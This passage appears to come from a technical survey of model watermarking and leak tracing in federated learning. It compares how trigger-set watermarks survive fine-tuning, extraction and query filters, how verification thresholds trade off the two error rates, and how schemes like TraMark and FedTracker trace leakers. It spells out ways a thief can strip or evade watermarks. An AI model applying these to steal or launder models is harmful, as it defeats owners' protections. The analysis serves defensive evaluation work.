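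All of these figures come from designers attacking their own schemes, and there is good reason to discount them. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked eleven published schemes for centrally trained models. Eight had passed fine-tuning tests by their own designers, but many of those eight failed in the 2021 tests. The next table gives the trigger-set accuracy of CIFAR-10 models that started at 100%.

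| Kind of trigger | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning by a thief who knows the kind of trigger | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with added text | 24.5% | 26.9% | 100% |
| Photographs with added noise | 99.1% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Images from an unrelated task | 99.1% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Abstract images (the scheme of Adi and colleagues) | 60% | 54% | 100% |
| Adversarial examples | 24% | 12% | 100% |

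The middle column of results matters most for federated learning, because it covers a thief who knew how the owner made the triggers but had never seen one. Watermarks that used noise or unrelated images survived ordinary fine-tuning almost intact but collapsed against this thief. WAFFLE's patterned noise is a published method, so a thief could well know how its triggers are made. The low figure for adversarial examples is also a concern for FedIPR, which uses triggers of that type, though in a different setting.

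Lee and colleagues counted a model as broken only if its test accuracy stayed within five points of the original. By that standard, ordinary fine-tuning brought 19 of the 55 models (eleven schemes on five datasets) below 10% trigger-set accuracy, and 36 below 80%.

Fine-tuning worked much better here than against WAFFLE, probably in part because the thief had more data. It had half of the test set, which for CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, and added pictures from another dataset, labelled by the stolen model. A single WAFFLE client has 500 images. Ten colluding clients would have 5,000, which is also about where Tekgul and colleagues place the limit of their scheme.

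### Copies trained on the stolen model's answers

A thief can also record the stolen model's answers to a large number of pictures and train a new network from scratch on those pictures and answers. This is called model extraction, and it removes the watermark as a side effect. The secret triggers are not among the thief's pictures, so the new network is not trained to give the wrong answers to them.

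An extracted model is strictly neither a copy nor an independent model, but the owner loses just as much as from a copy. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, models extracted from CIFAR-10 models still gave the watermark labels for 24% of the abstract triggers, 3.6% of the noisy photographs and 2% of the photographs with text. For unrelated images the figure was 95%, but it fell to 9% when the thief knew which kind of trigger to expect.

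Tekgul and colleagues set extraction aside because it reduces accuracy. That reason holds up for hard tasks but is weaker for easier ones. On the datasets with 100 and 200 classes, the extracted models were far less accurate than the originals. However, extraction brought 16 of the 55 models below 10% trigger-set accuracy while keeping their accuracy on the real task within five points of the original's.

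DAWN, a scheme by Szyller and colleagues, was built to detect copies trained on a model's answers. The owner's service returns wrong answers to a secretly chosen share of queries, under 0.5%, and those queries become the trigger set. A copy trained on the service's answers learns the wrong ones along with the rest. Copies of six models, extracted with two published attacks, gave between 71% and 100% of the wrong answers, above the 50% that the test required.

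DAWN is little use against a dishonest client, though. It works by intercepting queries sent to the owner's service, but a client in a federation has the model on its own machine and can query it directly.

But most of the watermark survived when *FedGMark* tested an attack in which the thief starts from the stolen parameters, instead of from scratch, and then trains on the model's answers. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, trigger-set accuracy fell from 90% to 87% for one type of network and from 89% to 70% for another.

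### What a certificate guarantees

Experiments can only show that a watermark survived the attacks researchers tried. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the watermark survives every attack of a certain kind, so its usefulness depends on how broad that kind is.

FedGMark's certificate covers attacks that replace layers. The owner trains several separate networks, called submodels, instead of one, and uses the answer most of them vote for. Each layer belongs to exactly one submodel, so a thief who changes one layer, however drastically, can change at most one vote.

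Suppose four submodels all give the assigned label to a trigger. If the thief rewrites one layer, at least three submodels still vote for that label, so it wins. If the thief rewrites two layers in different submodels, the vote may be tied. FedGMark breaks ties in favour of the label with the smaller number, so the assigned label then wins only if its number is smaller. If the thief rewrites layers in three different submodels, another label can win.

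The general rule has the same logic. If the winning label $A$ has $N_A$ votes and the runner-up $B$ has $N_B$, the answer can't change as long as the number of altered layers $r$ satisfies

$$r \le \frac{N_A - N_B + \mathbb{I}[A<B] - 1}{2},$$

where $\mathbb{I}[A<B]$ is 1 if $A$ has the smaller number and 0 otherwise. With four votes to none, this gives 2 if ties go to $A$ and 1.5, meaning one layer, if they don't. The *FedGMark* paper also proves that no larger number would be safe without knowing more about the submodels.

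The measurements closely match the theory. They assume a thief who can train an unmarked network of the same design, copy layers from it, and check the effect on some real triggers. The networks in this table are all GINs, with four submodels by default.

| Layers replaced | MUTAG | PROTEINS | DD | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% | 65% | 76% |
| 2 | 89% | 84% | 61% | 74% |
| 3 | 54% | 58% | 56% | 58% |
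| 4 | 23% | 46% | 32% | 36% |
| 5 | 16% | 39% | 21% | 27% |

Accuracy on the real task changed by less than four points throughout. The certificate is useful because, without submodels, replacing a single layer cut accuracy on the random-pattern watermark on MUTAG from 47% to 24%. But a thief who replaces four or five layers removes most of the watermark and keeps a good model. The owner can raise the certificate's limit by training more submodels, but the computation grows in proportion.

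The certificate doesn't cover fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes every layer a little and the certificate only covers changes to a limited number of layers, however large those changes are. The same goes for training on the model's answers. In experiments, FedGMark kept most trigger-set accuracies within a few points of the original against both, but the certificate doesn't guarantee those results. According to the *FedGMark* paper, an earlier certificate for centrally trained models allows changes to all the parameters at once, as long as their combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) stays below 1.2. For a network with millions of parameters, that is a very small change.

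A certificate also covers only the triggers the model has learned. On DD, the model gave the assigned label to 65% of the triggers, so the other 35% could not be certified.

### Services that recognise the test

The thief may leave the watermark in place and put a filter in front of the model. The filter looks for queries unlike normal ones, and the service answers those with a label other than the model's.

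Tekgul and colleagues trained a filter to detect trigger queries to CIFAR-10 models watermarked with patterned noise, using the thief's own images as examples of normal queries. They measured the share of triggers it caught and the share of ordinary photographs it wrongly flagged.

| Clients pooling data | IID: triggers caught | IID: photographs flagged | Non-IID: triggers caught | Non-IID: photographs flagged |
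|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 0.8% | 89.5% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 2.5% | 90.8% | 19.7% |
| 50 | 80.0% | 0.6% | 84.0% | 4.8% |

A single thief with IID data can bring a copied model below the threshold of 47 matches. If the service catches 64 of 100 triggers and answers those at random, about 6 of them will match by chance. Even if the model gives the assigned label for all of the other 36, the total is only about 42. Customers would hardly notice, because the filter wrongly catches fewer than one in a hundred of their queries.

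With non-IID data the filter is useless to a lone thief, because it flags more than half of all ordinary photographs. Tekgul and colleagues therefore see no real concern, since real clients' data are non-IID. But their non-IID split is extreme: each client has images of only two of the ten classes, so the filter flags images of the other eight as abnormal. The result for a client with an uneven sample of all ten classes would fall somewhere between the two columns, but the experiment doesn't show where. A thief might also collect normal images elsewhere, which is easy for cats and trucks but hard for tumour scans.

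Lee and colleagues found that filters worked against most of the schemes they tested. Their filter, trained on half of the test set, told triggers from ordinary images with at least 85% accuracy for 38 of the 55 models, where guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-10 it recognised noisy photographs 99.6% of the time, abstract images 67.5% and unrelated images 49.7%, which is no better than guessing.

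One scheme in that study took its triggers from the same collection as the ordinary training images. The filter was less effective against this scheme, at 78% on CIFAR-10 and 62.5% on MNIST, but fine-tuning left it with 1% of its triggers on CIFAR-10.

In RISE, the client mixes its triggers into a batch of normal test images so that the service doesn't get a hundred strange queries in a row. This may hide the test, but it doesn't help against a filter that judges each image separately.

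## Choosing the threshold and the number of triggers together

Before the test, the judge decides how many triggers to send and how many matches to require. These two numbers determine both error rates, so a threshold that protects innocent developers extremely well may also miss most damaged copies.

### Both error rates for one damaged copy

Suppose a thief fine-tunes a stolen ten-class model until it gives each trigger its assigned label with probability 0.6. Damage of this size is realistic. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model marked with abstract images kept 60% of its trigger labels after fine-tuning. If the judge sends $n$ triggers and requires $k$ matches, the test misses this copy with probability

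$$P(X<k)=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,n-j}.$$

This is the binomial formula for chance matches with 0.6 in place of 0.1, summed over the failing scores instead of the passing ones. With three triggers and two required matches, the copy fails if it gets none right (0.064) or exactly one right (0.288), so the test misses it 35% of the time. A guessing model passes 2.8% of the time. If the judge requires all three matches, a guessing model passes only 0.1% of the time, but the test misses the copy 78% of the time.

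The same thing happens with 100 triggers, where the numbers are much better on both sides.

| Matches required out of 100 | Guessing model passes | Damaged copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 40 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.002% |
| 46 | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.17% |
| 47 | 3.6 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.32% |
| 50 | 5.8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.7% |
| 55 | 5.9 × 10⁻²⁹ | 13% |
| 60 | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 46% |

Raising the threshold from 47% to 60% has no practical benefit, because a false-positive probability of 10⁻²¹ is already negligible. The higher threshold would also miss nearly half of the copies with this much damage.

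The number of triggers determines how low the threshold can go. The next table is for the same damaged copy and compares two limits on false positives, 10⁻³ and the $2^{-64}$ that WAFFLE uses. Each row except the last gives the lowest threshold that meets the limit.

| Limit on false positives | Triggers sent | Matches required | Damaged copy missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 22 | 8 | 0.7% |
| 10⁻³ | 50 | 14 | 0.0001% |
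| 2⁻⁶⁴ | 50 | 32 | 66% |
| 2⁻⁶⁴ | 89 | 43 | 0.97% |
| 2⁻⁶⁴ | 100 | 46 | 0.17% |
| 2⁻⁶⁴ (WAFFLE's published threshold) | 100 | 47 | 0.32% |

With 50 triggers, the strict limit misses the copy two times in three, and the loose limit misses it about once in 900,000 tests. The loose test is the one that *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* calibrated against real models. If the owner wants to miss the copy less than 1% of the time, the loose limit takes 22 triggers and the strict one takes 89. (Adding a 90th trigger makes things slightly worse. The required number of matches rises from 43 to 44, and the miss rate goes up to 1.3%.)

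These figures assume that each trigger survives or fails independently of the others. A copy normally answers the same image the same way every time, so the 0.6 is the probability that a trigger survives the thief's changes. With WAFFLE's patterned noise, all the triggers that share a pattern may well survive or fail together. Suppose the copy keeps each of the ten patterns with probability 0.6, and gives the assigned label for all ten images of each pattern it keeps and for none of the images of a pattern it loses. It still scores 60% on average, but it now needs five patterns to reach 47 matches, and it falls short 17% of the time instead of 0.32%. Using more patterns would lower that failure rate, but adding images with the same ten patterns wouldn't.

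The miss rate also depends heavily on how much damage the owner plans for. If the thief further reduces the probability of a match to 0.4, a threshold of 47 out of 100 misses the copy 91% of the time. Sending 200 triggers and still requiring 47% raises the miss rate to 97%, because the score varies less around 40%. But with 200 triggers, the judge can lower the threshold to 68 matches, or 34%, and still satisfy the $2^{-64}$ limit, which cuts the miss rate to about 3.5%. So the owner has to recalculate the threshold whenever the number of triggers changes, or extra triggers can raise the miss rate.

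### Setting the threshold with reference models

A threshold calculated from chance takes no account of how real models score on triggers. The judge can instead train some models, score them on triggers and use the scores to set the threshold. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to do this. In all three, the judge fixes one threshold for all claims before receiving any. To get the scores, the judge first trains a protected model and makes triggers for it, as an owner would. The judge then trains reference models, some independently and some, called extracted models, on the protected model's answers.

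Say five independent models score 5%, 8%, 9%, 11% and 12% on the triggers, and five extracted models score 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 75%.

| Rule | Threshold in the example | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score of any independent model | 12% | The accuser, honest or dishonest |
| Lowest score of any extracted model | 40% | The accused, innocent or guilty |
| Average over both groups | 34.5% | Neither side by design |

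The highest-independent rule makes it hard for a thief to escape detection, because a stolen copy usually scores far above 12%. But an innocent model can also score higher than all $N$ of the judge's reference models. If the suspect is independent and its developers trained it much as the judge trained the reference models, each of the $N+1$ models is equally likely to have the top score, so, ignoring ties, the suspect exceeds the threshold with probability $1/(N+1)$. With five reference models, that is one in six. Reducing it to one in a thousand would require 999 reference models, and reaching $2^{-64}$ is infeasible.

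The lowest-extracted rule has the same weakness in the opposite direction, since a new extracted copy falls below the judge's lowest score with probability $1/(N+1)$. A thief can also damage the copy until it drops below the threshold. Liu and colleagues consider the average the most sensible choice in practice and the lowest-extracted rule the hardest on a dishonest accuser. However, the average doesn't always lie between the other two thresholds. If the weakest extracted model in the example had scored 25% instead of 40%, the average would be 33%, and the lowest-extracted rule would be more lenient than the average.

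Reference models capture effects that the chance calculation assumes are absent, such as a model putting all noise images in one class. They also give some idea of how a copy will score, which cannot be calculated from $1/m$. In a federation, however, the judge may be unable to train them because the clients keep the data. Extracted models are also the wrong comparison when the thief is a client who already has the weights, and who would more likely sell a fine-tuned or pruned copy.

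Using a single threshold for every claim is also a problem, because claimants may send different numbers of triggers. If a judge applies the 46% threshold that suits 100 triggers to a claimant with 50, that claimant faces a much easier test.

The two approaches work better together. The judge can calculate the threshold from the number of triggers and classes, then score a few independent models and a few deliberately damaged copies. An independent model that scores near the threshold would be a sign that the assumptions behind the calculation are wrong for those triggers.

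### Error curves from sixteen models

In May 2026, Dai, Gao and colleagues measured both error rates over a range of thresholds in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*. Their setting is quite different from federated learning. They watermark a dataset by hiding a trigger in a small share of its images, then try to detect models trained on it. The models use contrastive learning, which trains a model without labels to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image.

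The owner sends the suspect model a varied set of clean images and measures how similar its outputs are to one another, then adds the trigger to the same images and measures again. The test score is the increase in similarity, not trigger-set accuracy. If the model has learned the trigger, its outputs for the triggered images are more similar to one another than its outputs for the clean ones.

Dai and colleagues had 16 suspect models for each combination of mark, dataset and output type. Four were trained on the marked dataset, one with each of four contrastive training methods. The other 12 were trained with the same methods on three other datasets. At each threshold, the researchers counted how many of the four passed (correctly) and how many of the 12 passed (falsely).

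The best threshold varied a lot between marks. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues suggest 0.10 to 0.14 for the two stronger marks and about 0.04 to 0.06 for the two weaker ones. On ImageNet100, which has larger photographs in 100 classes, the weaker marks failed at every threshold above zero.

With so few models, one or two scores can determine which threshold looks best. For the BLTO mark on CIFAR-10, when the service returns only its top label, as in most trigger-set tests, the four marked models scored between 0.114 and 0.167, and the highest of the 12 unmarked models scored 0.111. A threshold of 0.112 would classify all 16 correctly, but the gap between the two groups is less than 0.004. At 0.10, two of the 12 unmarked models pass, a false-positive rate of 17%. At 0.12, one of the four marked models fails, a false-negative rate of 25%.

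With only four marked models and 12 unmarked ones, the measured false-negative rate moves in steps of 25 percentage points and the false-positive rate in steps of about 8. Even if all four marked models pass and none of the unmarked ones do, the true false-negative rate could still be as high as 53% and the true false-positive rate as high as 22%, each at the 95% confidence level. Dai and colleagues also chose their recommended thresholds after seeing these same models, so the error rates on new models would probably be somewhat higher.

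The scores also don't fully match the description of the curves. For BLTO on CIFAR-10, when the service returns the model's internal features, Dai and colleagues report that every marked model passes at thresholds up to about 0.14. But one of the four scores they list for that case is 0.074, which would fail at 0.10. The curves are good evidence that some marks separate the two groups clearly and others don't, but they can't support a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

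### Tests that compare two sets of answers

The score of Dai and colleagues compares a model's behaviour on images with and without the trigger. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler version for classifiers. The owner chooses a target label and 100 images from another class, then records the probability the suspect model gives the target label for each image before and after adding a trigger, such as a small white square. The owner then uses a paired t-test to check whether the average rise is more than 0.5.

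If $\bar d$ is the average rise over the 100 images and $s$ is its standard deviation, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{100}} .$$

With an average rise of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, $t$ is 0.3/0.03 = 10. This is well above the 1.66 or so needed at the 5% level, so the test flags the model as marked. The test detected every marked model in all 100 repetitions, including one that gave the target label to only 74% of triggered images.

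Pairing the images cancels out a model's general bias towards a class, such as favouring "frog" for everything, because the same bias appears on the clean images. The 5% limits the risk of concluding that *this model's* average rise exceeds 0.5 when it doesn't. It doesn't measure how many innocent models respond to the trigger. If an innocent model does respond, because the trigger happens to resemble something in the target class, testing more images only strengthens the wrong conclusion. The experiments included no verification runs on unmarked models, so they give no false-positive rate. The test also needs the service to return probabilities, whereas the trigger-set test needs only labels.

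A judge could instead give the same triggers to the suspect and an independent reference model, then check whether the suspect gives the assigned labels significantly more often. But two innocent models can also differ significantly. In *DeepTracer*'s trials, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model scored 0.06% and the CutMix model 4.50%, which on 2,000 triggers is about one match against 90. If the judge used the ordinary model as the reference, any standard test would find a difference far too large for chance and wrongly implicate the CutMix model's developer. Both scores are well below *DeepTracer*'s 20% threshold, so the threshold test clears both models.

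Comparing the model with one reference model therefore shows only whether the two behave identically. The judge needs to know how much independent models vary among themselves, which again takes many reference models.

### Thresholds in federated papers

Few federated schemes state a number and explain it.

| Scheme | What has to reach the threshold | Threshold | How it is set |
|---|---|---|---|
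| WAFFLE | Trigger-set accuracy | 47% for 100 triggers and ten classes | Binomial formula, limit of 2⁻⁶⁴ |
| Yang and colleagues | Trigger-set accuracy | Depends on triggers and classes | Binomial sum must be negligible |
| FedIPR | Number of matches | Reported as p-values | Binomial formula with chance level 1/m |
| FedTracker (Shao and colleagues) | Trigger-set accuracy | $\epsilon_v$ | Left open in the definition |
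| RISE | Trigger-set accuracy | τ | Called "predefined" |
| *FedOT* | Share of matching bits in an image | τ | Left open in the definition |

The top three schemes rely on the chance level and independence, with the weaknesses already described. The other three don't give a value for the threshold, so anyone using them has to find one.

FedTracker uses a second threshold, $\tau_w$, in addition to $\epsilon_v$. The server stops training on the triggers once trigger-set accuracy passes $\tau_w$, and the judge later compares a suspect's accuracy with $\epsilon_v$. To evade the test, a thief has to lower trigger-set accuracy by roughly the difference between the two. In WAFFLE, the server aims for 98% and the test requires 47%, so the thief has to lower it by about 51 percentage points.

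RISE's triggers are ordinary images with a mark added, so a chance level of $1/m$ wouldn't be the right starting point for its threshold. The most useful figure in *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* comes from an experiment on free-riders, clients who join the federation without training. A free-rider who tried to forge a trigger by analysing the model got the claimed label 18.53% of the time. A threshold for proving participation should be above that, and RISE's weakest genuine watermark is well above it at 69.9%. However, the two figures come from different datasets, and the free-rider experiment had only one client who tried this forgery.

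*FedOT* splits its hidden bit string into two parts. The first *r* bits identify the federation, and the server uses the remaining bits to look for the client that leaked the model only if enough of the first *r* match. An unrelated image matches each bit about half the time, so the threshold could be set with the same formula as for a two-class model. With *r* = 32, even a perfect match on one image has a $2^{-32}$ probability of happening by chance, or about one in four billion. That is low enough for most purposes, but still far from WAFFLE's limit.

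Zhao and colleagues add a second preset threshold, σ, for a related problem, in which two clients' marked models respond too similarly to each other's triggers. They call this a collision if the average similarity reaches σ. A scheme that traces leaks needs this threshold because a suspect model that passes the test for two clients can't be traced to either of them.

### FLClear and the attempt to do without a threshold

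Gu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *FLClear* that statistical thresholds are arbitrary and hard for people to interpret, and they replace the trigger set with a picture. Each client chooses a recognisable image and a secret list of numbers, one for each class. An ordinary classifier turns a picture into a list of class scores, and the reversed network uses the same weights to turn a list into a picture. The client trains the model so that the reversed network produces the chosen image from the secret list and lists close to it, and something different from other lists.

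To verify ownership, the client supplies the secret numbers and the verifier looks at the resulting picture. A judge with no training in statistics can understand this, which is an advantage over a p-value.

But FLClear still has a threshold, τ. Verification combines inspection by eye with a numerical check, which accepts the picture if its structural similarity to the original (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) is at least τ. Gu and colleagues say that "choosing an appropriate verification threshold" can also counter a thief who trains a rival picture into the model.

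Their experiments show the usual trade-off. In the forgery test, an attacker who knows the client's picture searches for numbers that make the model produce it. The upper rows of the table give the share of 300 such attempts that pass, for one choice of training settings. The lower rows give the SSIM of the genuine picture after someone has altered the model.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
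|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgeries accepted at τ = 0.1 | 33.7% | 100% | 17.7% | 78.3% |
| Forgeries accepted at τ = 0.5 | 22.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forgeries accepted at τ = 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Genuine picture after 40% pruning | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Genuine picture after 4-bit rounding | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Genuine picture after overwriting | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

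A threshold of 0.9 rejects every forgery, but it also rejects the genuine Fashion-MNIST picture after all three alterations and the genuine CIFAR-100 picture after overwriting. A threshold of 0.5 accepts every genuine picture in the table and 22% of the MNIST forgeries. Each dataset has a threshold that works, but no threshold in the table works for all four. Even when none of 300 forgery attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 1%.

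A person who judges by eye also has to set a threshold, by deciding how blurred a picture can be before it no longer counts. Their error rates are harder to measure and may differ between judges.

FLClear also can't replace the threshold test for a model behind an API, because the verifier needs the model's weights to run the network backwards. The verifier also needs normalisation statistics that the client has saved from training.

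## Several owners in one model: separate trigger sets and repeated tests

A federation that finds a suspicious service wants to know whether the service is running its model and, if so, which client leaked it. Federated learning papers often treat these questions together, but they need different evidence. A watermark shared by every copy can show whether the service is running the model, but not which client leaked it. To find the leaker, the server has to mark each client's copy differently.

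Separate trigger sets alone don't show who leaked a model. In FedIPR, each client embeds its own set, but all clients receive the same averaged model, so every copy matches every client's set. A client can still use its match to claim a share in the model. *Who Leaked the Model?* adds that a leaker can choose not to disclose its own watermark.

Shao and colleagues distinguish ownership verification, which returns yes or no, from tracing, which comes afterwards and returns a client's number. Zhao and colleagues also require tracing to return a negative answer when the model came from outside the federation, which the most common tracing method can't do.

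### Why copies with different triggers collide

The obvious way to mark copies differently is to stamp a different small pattern on each client's triggers. *Who Leaked the Model?* tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Each client had its own 4 × 4 pixel pattern and one of the ten class labels, so ten clients shared each label. The server attributed each copy to the client whose triggers scored highest, and was right for fewer than 13% of them.

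The cause was collisions, in which one client's triggers also work on another client's copy. In about seven out of eight errors, the wrongly named client had the same label as the real one. The models had apparently learned to give their label to anything with a small odd patch, whatever the patch looked like. A server that can recognise only the label has to guess among the ten clients that share it, and would be right 10% of the time. In the paper's results for the last ten clients, seven of the eight errors named the lowest-numbered client with the right label, as a program does when several clients tie for the highest score.

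The researchers' scheme therefore gives each client its own label. A classifier's last layer turns the network's internal features into class scores. While embedding the watermark, the server replaces this layer with a secret one that has an output for every client, and trains each client's copy to activate that client's output on that client's triggers. The server then restores the ordinary layer before sending out the model. After one round of embedding with 100 clients, the server traced every copy correctly with the secret layer and 6% of copies without it.

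The scheme also worked with a larger group of 600 clients on a digit-recognition task. Copies matched 73% of their own triggers on average and about 10% of the best-scoring other client's triggers, and the server traced every copy.

To trace a suspect model, however, the judge has to attach the secret layer to it, which requires the model's internal features. An API that returns only labels doesn't provide them. The researchers suggest adding one shared trigger set for the black-box ownership test. In their experiment, copies returned the assigned label for 98.8% of these triggers, with no loss in tracing. If a suspect model is sold through such an API, the scheme can therefore show that it came from the federation, but not who leaked it.

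### TraMark

TraMark, the scheme in *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, traces a leak using only the labels a model outputs. The server has to keep the clients' watermarks separate during both embedding and averaging, because ordinary averaging would weaken each one and give every client the same mixture.

1. For the first half of training, the server runs ordinary federated averaging.
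2. It then picks the 1% of parameters with the smallest absolute values, which probably matter least to the real task, and reserves them for watermarks.
3. In each later round, it averages the clients' changes to the other 99%, but leaves each client's reserved parameters out of the average.
4. It trains each client's copy on that client's triggers for five steps, changing only the reserved parameters, and sends the copy back.

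If $\theta_i$ is client $i$'s previous model and $\Delta_i$ the change it made in local training, step 3 gives

$$\tilde\theta_i=\theta_i+M_m\odot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta_j+M_w\odot\Delta_i .$$

The mask $M_m$ is 1 for task parameters and 0 for reserved ones, $M_w$ is the reverse, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose two clients change a task parameter by 0.2 and 0.4, and a reserved parameter by 0.01 and −0.03. The task parameter changes by the average, 0.3, in both copies, but each copy keeps its own change to the reserved parameter.

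TraMark can't run with secure aggregation because its server needs each client's update separately. FedTracker (Shao et al.) needs only the aggregate.

The triggers are handwritten digits from MNIST, and the models are trained for other tasks. Client 3 gets 100 images of one digit, all with one label, and no other client has that digit or that label. To trace a copy, the server tests it on all ten digits and picks the client with the highest score. The table compares the results for ten clients, averaged over three runs, with the designers' own runs of FedTracker. The non-IID data are less uneven than in the two-digit split of McMahan and colleagues.

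| Task and data | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, TraMark | Copies traced, TraMark | Copies traced, FedTracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 92.6% | 91.2% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | 91.5% | 91.3% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 89.2% | 88.6% | 100% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 87.0% | 86.3% | 100% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 61.9% | 61.1% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 60.2% | 59.0% | 100% | 90% |
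| Tiny ImageNet, IID | 21.1% | 20.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, non-IID | 20.1% | 20.1% | 100% | 100% |

On average, TraMark lowered accuracy by 0.54 percentage points and traced 99.58% of copies (239 out of 240). It also traced every copy in a run with 100 clients, a vision transformer and ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

These results depend on the settings. With 50 triggers per client instead of 100, the server traced only 54% of copies. Reserving 0.5% of the parameters instead of 1% lowered the tracing rate from 99% to 84%. When tracing fails, the server still picks the highest-scoring client, so with 50 triggers it would have attributed nearly half of the leaks to an innocent client.

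Fine-tuning a copy for 30 passes or pruning 30% to 70% of it barely affected tracing. A published method for removing backdoors had more effect on CIFAR-10, cutting the share of copies traced from 100% to 90% and accuracy from 88.6% to 85.1%. The TraMark paper calls that loss of accuracy significant, but Tekgul and colleagues still count a thief as successful after losing up to five points.

The design has two weaknesses. Copies from the first half of training carry no watermark, so a client who saves the model in round 40 of 100 can leak it safely. Two clients who compare their copies can also see where the watermark is, because all the other parameters are identical. They could overwrite the reserved 1%, probably with little loss of accuracy. The paper acknowledges that colluding clients could locate the region. It suggests giving each client different task parameters too, but does not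 test this.

TraMark also needs a separate label for each client, so a ten-class model can serve only ten clients unless the server adds outputs. Increasing a CIFAR-10 model's outputs from ten to twenty lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, but a thief could presumably notice the extra outputs and delete them. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues avoid the limit in BlackCATT by using one trigger set for everyone and giving each client a different list of labels for it. With 100 triggers and ten classes, there are $10^{100}$ possible lists. The judge can also score every client from the same 100 answers, whereas testing 100 clients with separate trigger sets of that size would take 10,000 queries.

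### The highest scorer is always someone

TraMark's tracing procedure has no minimum score, so even for a model unrelated to the federation, it finds one client whose triggers score higher than the others'.

Suppose a developer outside the federation independently trains a ten-class model, and it guesses at random on ten clients' sets of 100 triggers each. Each client's expected score is 10%, but the chance that at least one client scores 15% or more is just over half. With 100 clients, the chance that at least one scores 18% or more is about 63%. The client with the highest score did not leak the model, because nobody in the federation ever had it.

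The designers put the expected false-positive rate at one divided by the number of classes, which they consider negligible for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. That gives 0.5%, an underestimate for their own experiment. With ten clients, the procedure compares ten scores however many classes there are. Given an unrelated model, it will confirm a judge's existing suspicion of a particular client one time in ten on average, and if the judge suspects nobody in particular, it will incriminate some client every time.

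Adding a threshold would rule out a model that guesses separately on each image, but it may not be enough here because all of a client's triggers have the same label. In the ten-class experiments, the ten clients' labels cover every class. An innocent model that classifies every handwritten digit as a truck would score 100% for the client whose label is "truck" and 0% for everyone else. It would pass any threshold, with the largest possible gap between the best and second-best scores. Real models probably spread the digits over several classes, but the TraMark paper reports tracing rates only for marked models.

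Choosing the highest scorer works well once the judge knows that *some* client leaked the model. It depends only on the order of the scores, which often stays the same when damage lowers all of them. In *Who Leaked the Model?*, thieves retrained CIFAR-10 copies on the model's own answers. This cut the average score from 100% to 66%, but the server still traced every copy. So the judge needs both rules, a threshold to decide whether the model is the federation's and then the highest score to find the leaker.

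### Ownership first, then tracing

FedTracker uses one watermark to test ownership and another to trace a copy. Every copy contains the same trigger set, which the judge tests through the API against a threshold. Each copy also has its own 128-bit string in its batch-normalisation weights, so tracing requires access to the weights. The server reads this string only after the ownership test succeeds.

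Two clients' strings could be so alike that a few damaged bits would make one look like the other. Shao and colleagues therefore search for a set of strings in which even the closest pair differs in as many places as possible. They also add up how strongly the number behind each bit agrees with the client's bit, capping each bit's contribution, rather than just counting matching bits.

Suppose two clients each match two of three bits, so a count of matching bits would tie them. Client A's wrong bit comes from a reading of 0.05 in the wrong direction, and client B's from a reading of 0.9. If correct readings are capped at 0.5 and all of them exceed the cap, A scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.95 and B scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1.

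Shao and colleagues, who designed FedTracker, traced every copy correctly in all their experiments, with up to 50 clients. In the comparison run by the team behind TraMark, a rival scheme, FedTracker traced only 50% to 60% of CIFAR-10 copies with ten clients, although both groups used a version of AlexNet. Owners should probably test FedTracker on their own models before relying on either result.

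Gai, Wang and colleagues, in *MFL-Owner* (2025), use the same two steps for models that handle both images and text. Such a model turns pictures and sentences into vectors, with each picture's vector close to its caption's. Each client uses the model through its own online service, and the thief copies the model by training on the vectors the service returns.

All clients share the same 512 noisy photographs, but the server pairs them with a different, unrelated sentence for each client. It then trains a matrix that moves the vectors of the photographs and the client's sentence closer together, and applies this matrix to everything the client's service returns. To protect ordinary use, the server keeps the matrix close to a rotation, which preserves all distances. An exact rotation would leave the photographs as far from the sentence as before, so the watermark depends on small departures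 from a rotation, and a stronger watermark does more harm to ordinary use. With this constraint, average accuracy on four classification tasks fell by at most 2.8 points, compared with 9 to 35 points without it.

The judge scores each client by how much closer its pairs are in the suspect model than in the unmarked original. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, that client is the suspected leaker. With five clients, each copy reacted most strongly to its own client's sentence. Gai and colleagues also trained with up to 40 clients, but report only performance on the ordinary task for those runs, so it is unclear how many sentences the scheme can tell apart. Their p-values, below $10^{-306}$, come from comparing distances with and without the watermark, and don't estimate how often an independent model would pass the test.

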